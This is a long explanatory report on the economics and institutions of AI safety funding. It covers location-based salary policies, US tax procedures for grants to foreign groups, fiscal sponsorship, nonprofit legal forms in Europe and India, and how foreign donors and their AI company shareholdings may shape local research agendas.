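Some employers use one pay scale for everyone. 2i2c, a nonprofit outside AI safety that provides computing services for research and education, doesn't vary pay by location or cost of living and doesn't negotiate individual salaries, according to its *Compensation and Benefits*. Its *Compensation philosophy* adds that 2i2c ties salaries to the American market, so staff in cheaper countries earn well by local standards.

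Before it moved to San Francisco, BlueDot Impact similarly advertised a job with one salary range for all locations. Its *AI Safety Program Manager* posting offered £60,000 to £100,000 to someone in London or anywhere else in the world, though BlueDot could still have considered location when choosing a figure within that range.

GovAI's salary midpoint for fellows is about 21% higher in Washington than in London. It can make exceptions when pay would stop a candidate from accepting an offer. In London, a 10% pension contribution, British payroll tax, and allowances for wellbeing and professional development raise the cost of employing someone on a £93,750 salary to about £126,000, before rent or project travel. Parents can get another £5,000 for childcare.

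Giving What We Can starts from average income in Oxford and initially adjusts half of base salary for local prices, according to *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits at Giving What We Can*. If the base salary is £50,000 and an employee lives somewhere half as expensive as Oxford, half of the salary stays at £25,000 and the other half falls to £12,500. The total is £37,500, a quarter less than in Oxford. The charity also pays a bonus for a few skills that are expensive to hire, such as software engineering, because what a programmer can earn elsewhere doesn't depend only on living costs.

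Some funders cap or fix the amount they pay toward salaries. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, capped the annual salary it would cover at $225,700 in 2025, though employers could pay more from other sources. The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships use a fixed living allowance, adjusted for the country where the researcher works. A salary cap can stop a group from spending a grant on one very expensive hire, but it may also stop the group from hiring the only engineer who could do the job.

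### Equal pay and its effect on local employers

One argument for equal pay across cities is that if two people do the same job equally well, one shouldn't earn less because she lives in Nairobi. Remote employers don't usually pay people less for choosing a smaller flat, and the choice of city can seem just as private. Pay that varies by city also rewards staff for moving to expensive ones, so a group that wants to build up research in Kenya may undermine that aim if its best staff can double their pay by going to London.

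However, equal salaries don't give people equal standards of living. BlueDot's minimum of £60,000 is modest for an experienced professional in London, but in Bengaluru it is more than four times what DAKSH offers a senior researcher. Equal pay is fairer to the people who are hired, but it means a grant can support fewer of them. At £60,000 each, a $300,000 grant in Bengaluru funds 2.6 person-years, compared with 6.6 at local pay.

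Foreign-funded AI groups can also harm other employers by hiring away their staff. *Research Associate* (Singh, 2025) lists a junior job at DAKSH at ₹1 million to ₹1.2 million, so someone who stays and reaches a senior post might earn about 55% more. An AI group with foreign funding could offer a much bigger raise immediately. If DAKSH lost its best researcher this way, the AI group's donors would see the added AI safety work but not the court reform work that was lost.

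The difference may be large in Nairobi too. Code for Africa's *AI ETHICS FELLOWSHIP* pays $500 a month for work on AI policies and risk assessments. ILINA wants to pay $12,000 to make its stipends comparable with those of other catastrophic-risk fellowships. That would be twice Code for Africa's monthly rate if ILINA's fellowship lasted a year, and eight times if it lasted three months. A young researcher who cares about both AI ethics and catastrophic risk might choose ILINA for the money.

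But the local nonprofit might have lost that person anyway. Technology companies in Bengaluru and Berlin also hire people with these skills, and some researchers emigrate. If a researcher would otherwise have emigrated, a well-paid local job keeps her in the country, where she can teach students and advise officials. The harm is probably greatest when several foreign-funded groups compete for a few senior people, such as the only professor in a city who can supervise work on alignment. One group that recruits three graduates in a city the size of Bengaluru is unlikely to affect wages much.

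For most groups, partly adjusting salaries for local living costs, as Giving What We Can does, is a sensible compromise. The case for covering the full difference is stronger when the employer requires someone to live in an expensive city, since the employee didn't choose the location. A group that recruits from universities could also offer part-time or joint posts, so that lecturers can do safety research and keep teaching.

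### Cost is not output

Job postings and the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate show what people's time costs, but none of these figures measures how much useful safety work a dollar buys.

On the figures in the first table, a researcher in Berlin has to produce 44% as much useful work as one in San Francisco to give the same value per dollar. In Bengaluru the threshold is 21%. Including $40,000 of computing per person raises these thresholds to 53% and 34%. If local salaries attract people of similar ability, a cheaper location is therefore better value unless it makes them much less productive.

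Researchers outside the Bay Area and London might be less productive because they have fewer experienced colleagues nearby. A new researcher in Bengaluru may have nobody to point out that her experiment can't answer her question, and she could lose three months that she would have saved if she had worked alongside colleagues in Berkeley. More experienced staff would reduce this problem, but they would be harder to hire at local salaries. For policy work, being local is often an advantage. A researcher in San Francisco would struggle to persuade French officials, even with a much larger budget than a group in Paris.

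A funder with several hundred finished grants could test this more directly by having reviewers score the results without knowing where the work took place, then comparing the scores with what each project cost. It would need to include projects that produced nothing and compare people at similar stages of their careers. Otherwise, the result might mostly reflect who had applied from each city. Policy projects would need a separate comparison, with reviewers who know the local politics.

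## Legal forms, fiscal sponsors and cross-border tax rules

Suppose an American private foundation wants to give $300,000 to the six-person policy group from the worked example, and the group is a registered association in Berlin. The foundation is exempt from most taxes on condition that its money goes to charity, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, doesn't automatically recognize a German association as a charity. The foundation therefore has to either show that the group is equivalent to an American public charity or track the grant until the group has spent it. If it does neither, it owes a tax of 20% of the grant, or $60,000, and much more if it doesn't correct the mistake.

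A foreign group needs neither procedure if the IRS recognizes it as a public charity, but it then has to file American returns, so applying is seldom worthwhile for a group with little American income. Grants to foreign government agencies are also exempt, according to CAF America, a charity that passes American gifts to organizations abroad. A public university may count as such an agency, which makes it easier for an American foundation to fund a university laboratory than an independent group in the same city.

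### Equivalency determination

An equivalency determination is a finding that a foreign group would qualify as an American public charity. Tax Notes' *Guidelines Issued on Equivalency Determinations for Public Charity Status* (2017) reproduces the IRS's rules. For the Berlin group, the process works like this:

1. The foundation, or a specialist service such as NGOsource, asks for the group's statutes in English, a description of its work and its accounts.
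2. An American-licensed lawyer or accountant, or a tax adviser registered with the IRS, checks that the group is charitable, has no owners who can take its profits, does little lobbying and stays out of elections. If the group closes, its assets must go to another charity or a government.
3. The adviser checks where the group's income comes from.
4. The adviser writes an opinion, which the foundation can rely on for up to two years.

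A German lawyer can advise on German law but can't sign the opinion without an American license. The group's own sworn statement usually isn't enough, though it can supply facts for the opinion. The Mott Foundation, for example, asks foreign applicants for a full set of sworn statements with their first application and every six years after that, and for shorter updates in between.

The third step is hard for AI safety groups because they have few donors. Public support must normally make up at least a third of a donation-funded charity's income over five years, or at least 10% if other evidence shows that the charity serves the public. Gifts from one private donor count only up to 2% of the group's total income. The Berlin group raises €2.75 million in five years, so each private donor counts for at most €55,000. If three private donors provide everything, its public support is €165,000,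 or 6%, and it fails. Groups in their first five years can qualify by showing that they expect broader support, and schools and universities are exempt from the test.

National Philanthropic Trust's *International Grantmaking from a Donor-Advised Fund* puts the average wait at about ten weeks for a group that has never had an equivalency determination, and four to six weeks for one with a current determination at NGOsource. Donors can pay extra to get a new determination in about four weeks. A repeat request also costs less, according to NGOsource's *Equivalency Determination on File "Badge"*, so later American funders benefit from the first one's request.

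### Expenditure responsibility

Under expenditure responsibility, the foundation makes sure that the group spends the grant on the agreed charitable work, but doesn't have to show that the group resembles an American charity. Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must look into the group's managers and history before paying. The group then signs an agreement to keep records, report every year and repay any money it doesn't use for the grant's purpose. The foundation must also report the grant on its own tax return. If it doesn't, the whole grant can become taxable, even if the group spent the money properly.

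CAF America compares its own terms for the two routes in an undated guide:

| | Equivalency determination | Expenditure responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | $1,000 | $400 |
| Review | 6 to 8 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Eligibility lasts | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Separate accounts for the grant | No | Yes |
| Annual reports until the money is spent | No | Yes |
| Evidence of public support | Yes | No |

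Expenditure responsibility is the cheaper route, but it can leave the recipient worse off. CAF America's *Expenditure Responsibility & Equivalency Determination* rules out general support under this route, so a group that fails the income test may get only project grants, with the overhead problems described earlier. A foundation can choose either route without first ruling out the other. The Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* recommends equivalency for general support and long relationships, and expenditure responsibility for one-off grants or groups that can't produce old accounts.

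Expenditure responsibility also restricts policy work, because the group must promise not to spend the grant on influencing legislation. American tax law counts foreign legislation too, so the Berlin group couldn't use the money to lobby members of the European Parliament to amend the AI Act. It could usually use the grant to publish a balanced study of the Act, and it could lobby with money from other sources.

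### Donor-advised funds and companies

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when the money goes in and later recommends grants, but the charity owns the money and decides whether to make them. Under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), the charity owes a 20% tax if it pays an individual from such an account, or if it pays a foreign nonprofit without using one of the two procedures. A manager who knowingly approves such a payment can owe another 5%, up to $10,000.

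The charity that runs the account usually arranges the paperwork and charges the donor for it. According to National Philanthropic Trust's *Specialized Grantmaking Services* (2022), donors with less than $5 million in their accounts paid $1,750 for each international grant. That is 0.6% of a $300,000 grant but 35% of a $5,000 grant. Donors making small grants abroad are therefore better off giving through an ordinary public charity, which doesn't have to follow either procedure when it spends its own money. It must still ensure that the money serves a charitable purpose.

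Some rich Americans use a limited liability company for philanthropy instead, because it can pay foreign groups, individuals or lobbying campaigns without either procedure. But its owners get no charitable deduction for the money they put into it.

Coefficient Giving has such a company but doesn't use it to make grants. According to *Our Structure*, the company employs the staff who investigate grants, while the money comes from a public charity, donor-advised funds, the Good Ventures Foundation and an "action fund". The action fund is a social welfare organization, which American law allows to lobby much more than a charity. Two groups with the same investigator may therefore face different paperwork if their money comes from different sources.

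The source also matters for the income test. American rules generally count a grant from a community foundation in full, even if it comes from one rich person's donor-advised fund. If the Berlin group got half its income from one such fund and the rest from two private donors, its public support would be 54%, and it would pass easily despite depending on three donors.

Funders outside the United States don't have to follow these rules when they give their own money directly. For example, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, so the relevant laws for a grant from it to a group in Berlin would be Swiss and German.

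### How fiscal sponsorship works

A group without charitable status can ask a fiscal sponsor to receive grants on its behalf. An American sponsor is a public charity, so an American foundation makes an ordinary domestic grant to the sponsor, which handles the rest.

Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a typical arrangement in which the sponsor, an American research nonprofit, hosts a few outside teams. The sponsor accepts projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year and start within six months.

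1. The project has a call with Convergence and explains its work, its funding and when it needs to start.
2. Convergence checks that the work is charitable and that it has the capacity to host the project. It answers within two weeks.
3. The two sides sign an agreement, and the donor pays Convergence.
4. Convergence keeps about 7% of what the project spends and holds the remaining money for it.
5. The project recruits and manages its team. Convergence issues contracts, pays people, keeps the books and files tax returns.

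The sponsorship fee on a $300,000 grant is about $20,000. Ashgro, which specializes in AI safety, usually charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, or $15,000 to $30,000 on a grant of that size. Its price depends on the project's size, staff and complexity. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* offers sponsorship, recruitment and other operational help, but doesn't advertise a standard fee. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor for regrantors' budgets. The *Founder Toolkit*, a guide for new AI safety organizations last updated in March 2026, also lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, SparkWell and a general sponsor with more than 600 projects.

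A sponsor is an expensive way to avoid a $1,000 equivalency determination for a group that already has a charity and an accountant. A new project gets more for its money. The six-person group spends €24,000 a year on bookkeeping, payroll, audit and legal advice, and €47,000 on an operations manager. A sponsor charging 7% of its budget would cost €38,500, which is worth paying only if the group could then do without the manager. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of Rethink Priorities' sponsorship team, acknowledges that organizations big enough to need several operations staff may benefit less from sponsorship.

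An American sponsor still has to get the money to a project in Berlin. If the project is legally part of the sponsor, the sponsor pays the project's staff and suppliers there. If the project has its own German association, the sponsor makes a grant to the association and must keep enough control over the money to ensure that it is spent for charitable purposes. Epistea has both an American charity, which can receive a foundation's grant for ACS without a foreign-grant procedure, and a Czech association, which can operate under local law.

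### What goes wrong with sponsors

A sponsor can close or stop hosting projects. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and several other projects. In December 2023 it announced that it would turn them into separate organizations. The projects had time to prepare but still had to set up new entities and move staff, contracts and money.

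It is worse when a sponsor fails suddenly. The San Francisco Parks Alliance, which sponsored dozens of community groups, closed in 2025 after spending millions of dollars of restricted money on its own running costs, and some groups lost their savings. A project should therefore ask whether the sponsor keeps the project's money in a separate account, read the sponsor's audited financial statements, and agree in advance where the project's remaining money will go if either side ends the arrangement.

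Sponsors and projects also have quieter disputes over control of staff. When a sponsor employs a project's staff, the sponsor's board is legally responsible for them and has the final say on hiring, dismissal and pay. A project leader in Berlin may want to hire someone immediately and find that the sponsor can't employ people in Germany. Sponsors can also solve such problems. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AI Safety Info credits Ashgro with helping the project work out how to pay a global team.

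Limits on policy work can be harder to overcome, because all of a sponsor's projects share one lobbying allowance. Under a formula that many American charities use, a charity that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. If one project uses the whole allowance, the others can't lobby. Sponsors can also refuse lawful work that they consider too risky. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager had a similar problem with grants close to policy when the fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

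### Choosing a legal form

A group that expects to last usually sets up its own legal entity. The times below are rough estimates for a simple application.

| Form | Set-up | Tax relief for donors | Political activity | Where AI safety fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French association | 1 to 4 weeks; two founders | If it serves the general interest; the tax office can confirm this, often within 6 months | Advocacy allowed, but no relief for mainly political groups | Science or education |
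| German e.V. (association) | 2 to 4 months; seven founders | After the tax office approves its statutes | Only in support of its charitable purpose; no party support | Research or education |
| German gGmbH (charitable company) | 1 to 3 months; €25,000 capital | As for an e.V. | As for an e.V. | As for an e.V. |
| Swiss Verein (association) | Days; tax exemption takes months | After the canton grants exemption | Allowed if secondary to a public purpose | Science, education or other public benefit |
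| Dutch stichting (foundation) | 1 to 2 weeks, through a notary | With "ANBI" status, which takes about 2 months | Advocacy allowed; at least 90% of work must benefit the public | Science or education |
| Belgian international association (AISBL) | 2 to 4 months, by royal decree | Separate approval, in narrow categories | Advocacy allowed and common | Easy for the form, harder for tax relief |
| Indian public trust | 2 to 6 weeks | After tax registration and approval | No party politics | Education or "general public utility" |
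| Indian Section 8 company | 1 to 2 months | As for a trust | As for a trust | As for a trust |

None of these countries lists AI safety as a charitable purpose, but most groups don't need them to. A laboratory can register as a scientific organization and a fellowship as an educational one. German law also lists disaster protection, and lets the authorities recognize unlisted purposes that benefit the public in a similar way. A new group would probably find it quicker to describe its work as research than to persuade a local tax office that advanced AI could cause a disaster.

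Campaigning is more difficult, especially in Germany. In 2019 the country's highest tax court ruled against Attac, a network critical of globalization, which had argued that its campaigns were political education. The court held that education doesn't include promoting one's own solutions to political questions. A charity can still try to influence politics in support of a purpose on the list, such as environmental protection. AI safety isn't on the list, so a German group campaigning to pause AI development would be more likely to lose its charitable status than one that publishes research on dangerous capabilities. A Dutch foundation has more freedom to run that kind of campaign.

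A legal form that works at home can cause problems with American donors. German law lets the founders of a gGmbH take back their original capital if the company closes, but American rules require the assets to go to charity or a government. The founders can avoid this conflict by giving up their claim in the statutes, which is much easier before the first American grant than during it.

India's new income tax law, in force since April 2026, limits business income to 20% of receipts for charities that qualify under the "general public utility" category. That could be a problem for a Bengaluru group that wants to fund itself through contracts. Both Indian legal forms also need separate permission under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) to receive foreign money.

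### Gifts between European countries

In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state can't refuse a tax deduction for a donation just because the charity is in another member state. The donor must have a chance to show that the foreign charity meets the requirements of the donor's own country. The case concerned Hein Persche, a German donor who gave goods worth about €18,000 to a care home in Portugal. His tax office had refused the deduction because the home wasn't in Germany.

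Because the judgment didn't create a European charity status, a German claiming tax relief on a gift to a group in Paris still has to show that the group satisfies German law, which may mean translating its statutes and accounts. Charities elsewhere in the EU can now apply to join Germany's public register of eligible recipients, so a group can go through the process once for all its German donors. Britain, which has left the EU, now limits tax relief to British charities.

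Transnational Giving Europe, a network of foundations, offers a way to avoid the paperwork. The German donor gives to the network's German partner and gets a German tax receipt. The partner checks the Paris group and passes the money on. It usually keeps about 5% of a modest gift, so about €9,500 of a €10,000 donation would reach the group. The King Baudouin Foundation and Fondation de France are partners. The network carries out donors' wishes and doesn't look for grantees, so the group still has to find the donor.

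### Grants to individuals

American rules make individuals harder to fund than organizations. Donor-advised funds can't pay individuals. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, they also can't pay a university to support a named student, although the university may choose the student itself. A private foundation must get the IRS to approve its procedures before it gives individuals grants for study or travel, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Expenditure Responsibility Primer* (2010). Most individuals in AI safety therefore get their funding from public charities.

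The recipient's country decides whether a grant is taxable there. Germany exempts some research scholarships, but the payer normally has to be a public body or a charity recognized under German or similar EU rules, and the money can't exceed what the recipient needs for living costs and research. A scholarship that requires particular work in return doesn't qualify. A researcher in Berlin with a $50,000 grant from California may therefore owe income tax, and will probably have to pay for her own health insurance. Applicants have reason to budget for both, since they could be left with much less than the full grant.

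Work in the United States can also be subject to American tax. A charity that pays a stipend to a visiting foreign researcher may have to withhold 30%, or 14% for some student and exchange visas, unless a tax treaty reduces or eliminates the tax.

### VAT and staff abroad

A contract for a report or a test is usually subject to value-added tax (VAT), but a grant normally isn't, because the donor gets nothing in return. In a country with a 20% rate, a group that quotes €60,000 as its full price for taxable work owes €10,000 of it in VAT. If it quotes €60,000 plus VAT, the customer pays €72,000 and the group keeps €60,000. Small suppliers and some nonprofits are exempt, EU institutions can generally buy without VAT, and a business customer in another EU country usually accounts for the tax itself.

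VAT is a less visible cost for grant-funded groups. A company can usually reclaim the VAT on its laptops and rent, but a group can't reclaim it on purchases for work that it gives away. A group that sells some of its work and gives the rest away has to divide its purchases between the two, which adds to its accounting work.

A French group that wants to employ one person in Berlin can register as an employer in Germany and run a payroll there, or leave the payroll to an employer-of-record service. List prices for these services are commonly around $600 a month, or $7,200 a year. That would add 10% to the $69,700 in salary and charges for the Berlin researcher in the earlier comparison, and 34% to the cost of the researcher in Bengaluru.

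The service doesn't remove every legal risk. Germany generally treats these arrangements as labor leasing, which requires a license and limits one person's assignment to 18 months in most cases. Paying the person as a contractor is cheaper, but if she works fixed hours under the group's direction, the authorities may decide that she is an employee and demand unpaid social contributions.

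## Whether foreign funders shape local agendas

If an American foundation funds a Berlin group under expenditure responsibility, the group can't use the money to lobby the European Parliament. That restriction comes from American tax law and applies whatever the foundation thinks of the AI Act. Donors' opinions can also affect what a group works on, usually without a contract clause requiring it.

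### Four channels of influence

Suppose a small group in Nairobi cares about both the risk that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons and the treatment of Kenyans who label data for AI companies. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that some of these workers took home less than $2 an hour for reading violent and sexual text. A foreign funder concerned only with the weapons risk could affect work in Nairobi in four ways.

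| Channel | What happens in Nairobi | What it would look like in data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | The funder supports groups that already work on weapons, and groups that work on labor run out of money | Each group's topics stay the same, but the mix of surviving groups changes |
| Named topics | The funder announces a call on weapons, and the group applies | Several groups propose similar work soon after the call and drop it when the money ends |
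| Anticipation | The group guesses what the funder wants and drops labor from its plans | Topics change before any grant, even at groups the funder later rejects |
| Conditions | The funder requires or forbids certain work or statements | Grant agreements contain the terms, or the funder withdraws money after a breach |

All four cases would look the same in a list of grants, which would show weapons projects in Nairobi. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the groups' plans from before they applied, and the plans of groups that received no funding.

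Funders in this field openly choose grantees based partly on beliefs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets its donors' priorities "play a guiding role", though its evaluators may recommend other work. Evaluators also have little time to assess unfamiliar arguments. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, wrote that he had worked more than the hours SFF required and still had to rely heavily on heuristics. He warned readers that their worldview might be very different from his. He also found more high-quality applications in 2025 than in earlier years, many of them from groups growing faster than SFF could support. When there isn't enough money for every good application, an evaluator's expectations about AI can determine which ones are funded.

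Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sat on the main panel of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. Campos and Schiff write that MIRI and an Oxford institute produced most of the field's early influential articles and emphasized concepts, such as "alignment", that researchers and officials still use. A group that already thinks in those terms has less to explain to panelists like Bourgon and Soares. SFF also looks for other perspectives. Its fairness panel that year included Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who comes from a different part of AI policy.

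Calls for proposals limit topics more directly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due in January 2026, was open to applicants worldwide, but only for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Project Tailwind has a list of initiatives that Coefficient wants to fund, and its software rejects submissions on other subjects, according to Manifund. The Nairobi group could apply to either, but not for its work on data labelers.

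It would have a better chance at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where applicants can flag a proposal for the freedom or fairness track. Shapira (2026), an evaluator on the main track, lists empowering "the global majority" among the fairness track's aims in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* The labor project might fit that aim, but the track would also give the group a reason to describe its weapons research in terms of empowerment.

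Anticipation is the hardest channel to observe, because nobody records the projects that a director decided not to propose. Even evaluators have a reason to anticipate donors' wishes. In the forum post *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 evaluator says that evaluators compete to convince donors to fund their recommendations. SFF's Speculators get a larger budget when later evaluators like their choices. Applicants may therefore be guessing what a Speculator will like, while the Speculator guesses what will appeal to evaluators who must in turn persuade a donor.

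### SFF's conditions on public statements

In the fall of 2026, SFF gave the clearest example of a funder setting conditions. The company that runs its rounds, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. According to Manifund, it also doesn't want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF had already paid him a Speculation Grant, but the donors won't pay the rest.

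The rule on coarsening is much vaguer than the rule on violence, which is easy to defend and fairly easy to follow. If a campaigner accuses an AI company's executives of gambling with everyone's lives, one reader may think it fair comment and another inflammatory. Political language also differs between countries, so a French group can't easily predict whether a slogan that sounds ordinary at a demonstration in Paris will alarm someone in California who reads it in translation.

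SFC consults nine outside organizations about disputed grants, including the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The other five are unnamed. SFC now says it wrongly described this panel in earlier messages as able to approve or veto grants. Anyone who believed those messages had a reason to avoid offending the organizations on the panel.

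The withdrawal came after SFF had announced the recommendation, so any group still waiting for its money now has a reason to be careful in public. One explicit condition could therefore lead many groups to censor themselves. However, the case involved a single researcher rather than an organization abroad, and it doesn't show that SFF punishes groups for criticizing AI companies.

Lightcone Commons is a partial alternative for applicants who dislike these rules. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka promises "no vetoes or constraints" on the platform's recommendations. Donors still control their own money, however, and Tallinn and Moskovitz helped fund the first round. A group that SFF rejects for its tone would have different evaluators at Lightcone Commons but two of the same donors.

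### The case for influence

The strongest evidence that foreign funders influence local groups is how similar the funded groups are. SFF's recipients in Prague, Nairobi and Singapore all do or support AI safety research, and groups from Berlin to Nairobi commonly train newcomers. These places have different economies, languages and problems with AI, so one might expect their groups to differ more.

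Local institutions spend their money on subjects other than catastrophic risk. The Indian government chose projects on issues such as bias and privacy, and the European AI & Society Fund concentrates on rights and social justice. These choices are an imperfect guide to what people in India or Europe want, but they suggest that few local funders would have chosen catastrophic risk.

Pay can have the same effect on individuals. If ILINA's higher stipends draw enough graduates away from AI ethics, Kenya will have more specialists in catastrophic risk and fewer in data labelers' rights, even though no donor told anyone what to study.

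Donors also want influence, at least over AI companies and policy. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna often fund research, advocacy and lobbying to shape the work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, an industry she believes the United States regulated almost out of existence because of early accidents. She thinks more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. Many people in Europe would disagree, including those who favor less nuclear power. A group that wants to stop advanced AI altogether might hesitate to say so when applying to Coefficient.

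Research on an older movement suggests that funders can change an organization's agenda gradually. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that money from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, helped move the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, away from its campaign against lynching and toward education in the 1920s. She could make that case because archives hold letters in which the two organizations discussed their priorities. No comparable correspondence between AI safety groups and their donors seems to be public.

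Government grants offer a cruder example, with the pressure visible in public records. R&D World's *NIH employees warn of ‘institutionalized destruction’* (2026) cites an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former official of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He found that the titles of more than 700 multi-year NIH grants changed in 2025 to avoid disfavored terms. Software had flagged words in existing grants, and NIH staff then had to ask researchers to renegotiate the text. A new title may not change the research, but officials also asked for substantive changes, such as adding genetic influences to a depression study in its fourth year. Someone checking whether donors had changed an AI safety group's work would similarly have to read what the group produced, since its mission statement might change for show or stay the same while the work changed.

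### The case against influence

Many founders held their views before anyone paid them. Jessica Pu Wang started Safe AI Germany with her own money. Campos and Schiff date MIRI's work on the dangers of AI to 2005, when only a small group of private donors supported it. In their account, the field's ideas and its donors developed together. Donors and researchers therefore influenced each other, and some of today's donors presumably learned to worry about AI from the people they now fund.

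Defenders can also argue that catastrophic risk is a local problem too. An engineered virus would kill people in Nairobi as well as in San Francisco, and probably more of them where hospitals have fewer beds. Few people criticize malaria researchers in London for not studying local diseases instead. This is a good answer to the claim that a Kenyan group has no business studying AI catastrophes, but a less convincing explanation of why so few groups combine that work with problems closer to home.

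Core funding leaves a group free to choose its topics while the money lasts. But the group will want another grant in a year or two, and the same people may decide on it, so a long core grant protects independence much better than a short one.

The best evidence against funder influence comes from groups that criticize companies in which their donors hold shares. SFF supports PauseAI Global's campaign to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Shapira describes Tallinn, SFF's original donor, as one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic, whose business depends on developing such systems. SaferAI, another SFF grantee, publishes ratings that could reflect badly on any AI company.

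PauseAI may threaten Tallinn's investments, and a donor who only wanted to protect his shares wouldn't fund it. But PauseAI largely shares Tallinn's opinions. His published priorities include speed limits on AI training, committees that could veto a model's release, and off-switches. His grant to PauseAI is therefore strong evidence that his financial interests don't shape his funding, but only weak evidence that he doesn't favor groups that agree with him.

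Statements about funders' influence from the groups themselves come mostly from Europe. The European AI & Society Fund, for example, has complained about the Future of Life Institute's prominence. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which takes money from AI safety donors, but he evidently still felt able to discuss the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" in his chapter with Schiff. Groups in India, Africa and Latin America seem to have published very little about their funders' influence, either to complain about it or to deny it. This may be because they have no complaints, or because they have too few other funders to risk making one.

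### Comparing groups before and after a grant

Safe AI Germany was bringing newcomers into the field before its first outside grant, and it still does. It began online, and the main change is that Wang now plans a residential program in Berlin. Two of its funders, the Foresight Institute and the foundation behind the GTR fund, have a base in the city. Their funding may have drawn the program there, but a national organization might well choose the capital anyway.

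SaferAI began rating AI companies in 2024, before its 2025 grants from Adam Gleave and SFF, and continued to work on risk management afterwards. The most visible additions to its work were the review of UK AISI's methods and the risk modeling for the European Commission. Government customers specified both jobs, so the clearest change in its work followed public contracts, not philanthropic grants.

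Both comparisons are imperfect. SaferAI already had several backers in early 2025, so it may have adapted to donors' interests before these grants. Lists of published work also leave out plans a group abandoned.

Comparing groups that work on the same law helps to separate the influence of a donor's country from that of its cause. SaferAI, which works on the EU's AI Act, has received Estonian and American money and studies chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The European AI & Society Fund's grantees also work on the Act with some American money, but they pursue social justice. The GTR fund is German, but its priorities include loss of control and weapons and resemble those of donors around San Francisco.

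A funder's cause predicts a group's topic much better than the funder's nationality does. The Ford Foundation and Jaan Tallinn both help fund work in Brussels with dollars, but they support different agendas. Replacing American donors with Germans like Jan Beckers would barely change what AI safety groups study, while replacing them with the Indian government or an older European foundation would probably change it a great deal.

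Selection and topic-based calls can account for most of this pattern without any group changing its mind. Anticipation is very likely too, since applicants for any money try to please, but there is little direct evidence of how much it changes their work. If SFF let researchers see old applications, they could estimate the effect of a grant by comparing groups that narrowly won money with groups that narrowly missed it, and checking whether the winners had moved closer to the donors' priorities two years after the decision. This would largely remove the effect of selection, but it would miss much of the anticipation because both sets of groups had written their applications for the same readers.

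### Donors' shares in AI companies

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Forbes India valued Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to direct any large profit to philanthropy and avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. Neither they nor their foundation owns part of OpenAI, although the foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

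A donor who owns shares in Anthropic could gain from weak regulation, or from strict regulation if it hurt less careful competitors more than Anthropic. His support for tough safety rules therefore doesn't prove that he is disinterested. Suspicion about his motives may damage a policy group he funds in Brussels even if he never interferes, because a company's lobbyists can mention his shares whenever the group proposes a rule.

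Donors who put their Anthropic shares in a nonprofit vehicle can't spend the profit on themselves. But if the company's value doubles, they will have more to give away, and organizations that depend on them may benefit. This conflict of interest is weaker than one involving personal profit, but it extends to the grantees.

Coefficient Giving went further in October 2026. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, its standard practice will be to donate its shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bed nets. If Coefficient put $10 million into a company that tests AI models and the shares later became worth $100 million, AMF would get the $100 million and Coefficient would get nothing. According to AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work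 "credibly independent". AMF says Coefficient could invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, but nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

This is a serious safeguard for new investments, but it applies "going forward", so it doesn't cover the couple's older stake in Anthropic. It also doesn't bind Tallinn, who gives through SFF, and Coefficient can choose a different recipient later.

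Money is also interchangeable. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million of its own funding for AMF's bed nets. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) adds $2 billion for malaria over two years. If AMF sold its shares for $100 million, Coefficient could move $100 million of its malaria funding to AI policy. It has announced no such plan, and its malaria giving is growing. But because Coefficient already funds bed nets on this scale, it has an indirect interest in AMF's shares, whose sale would pay for more nets.

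Coefficient Giving also bars its employees from trading shares on its restricted list or using confidential information to invest, and its legal team can require an independent reviewer for a grant. The public summary of these rules doesn't mention the donors' investments.

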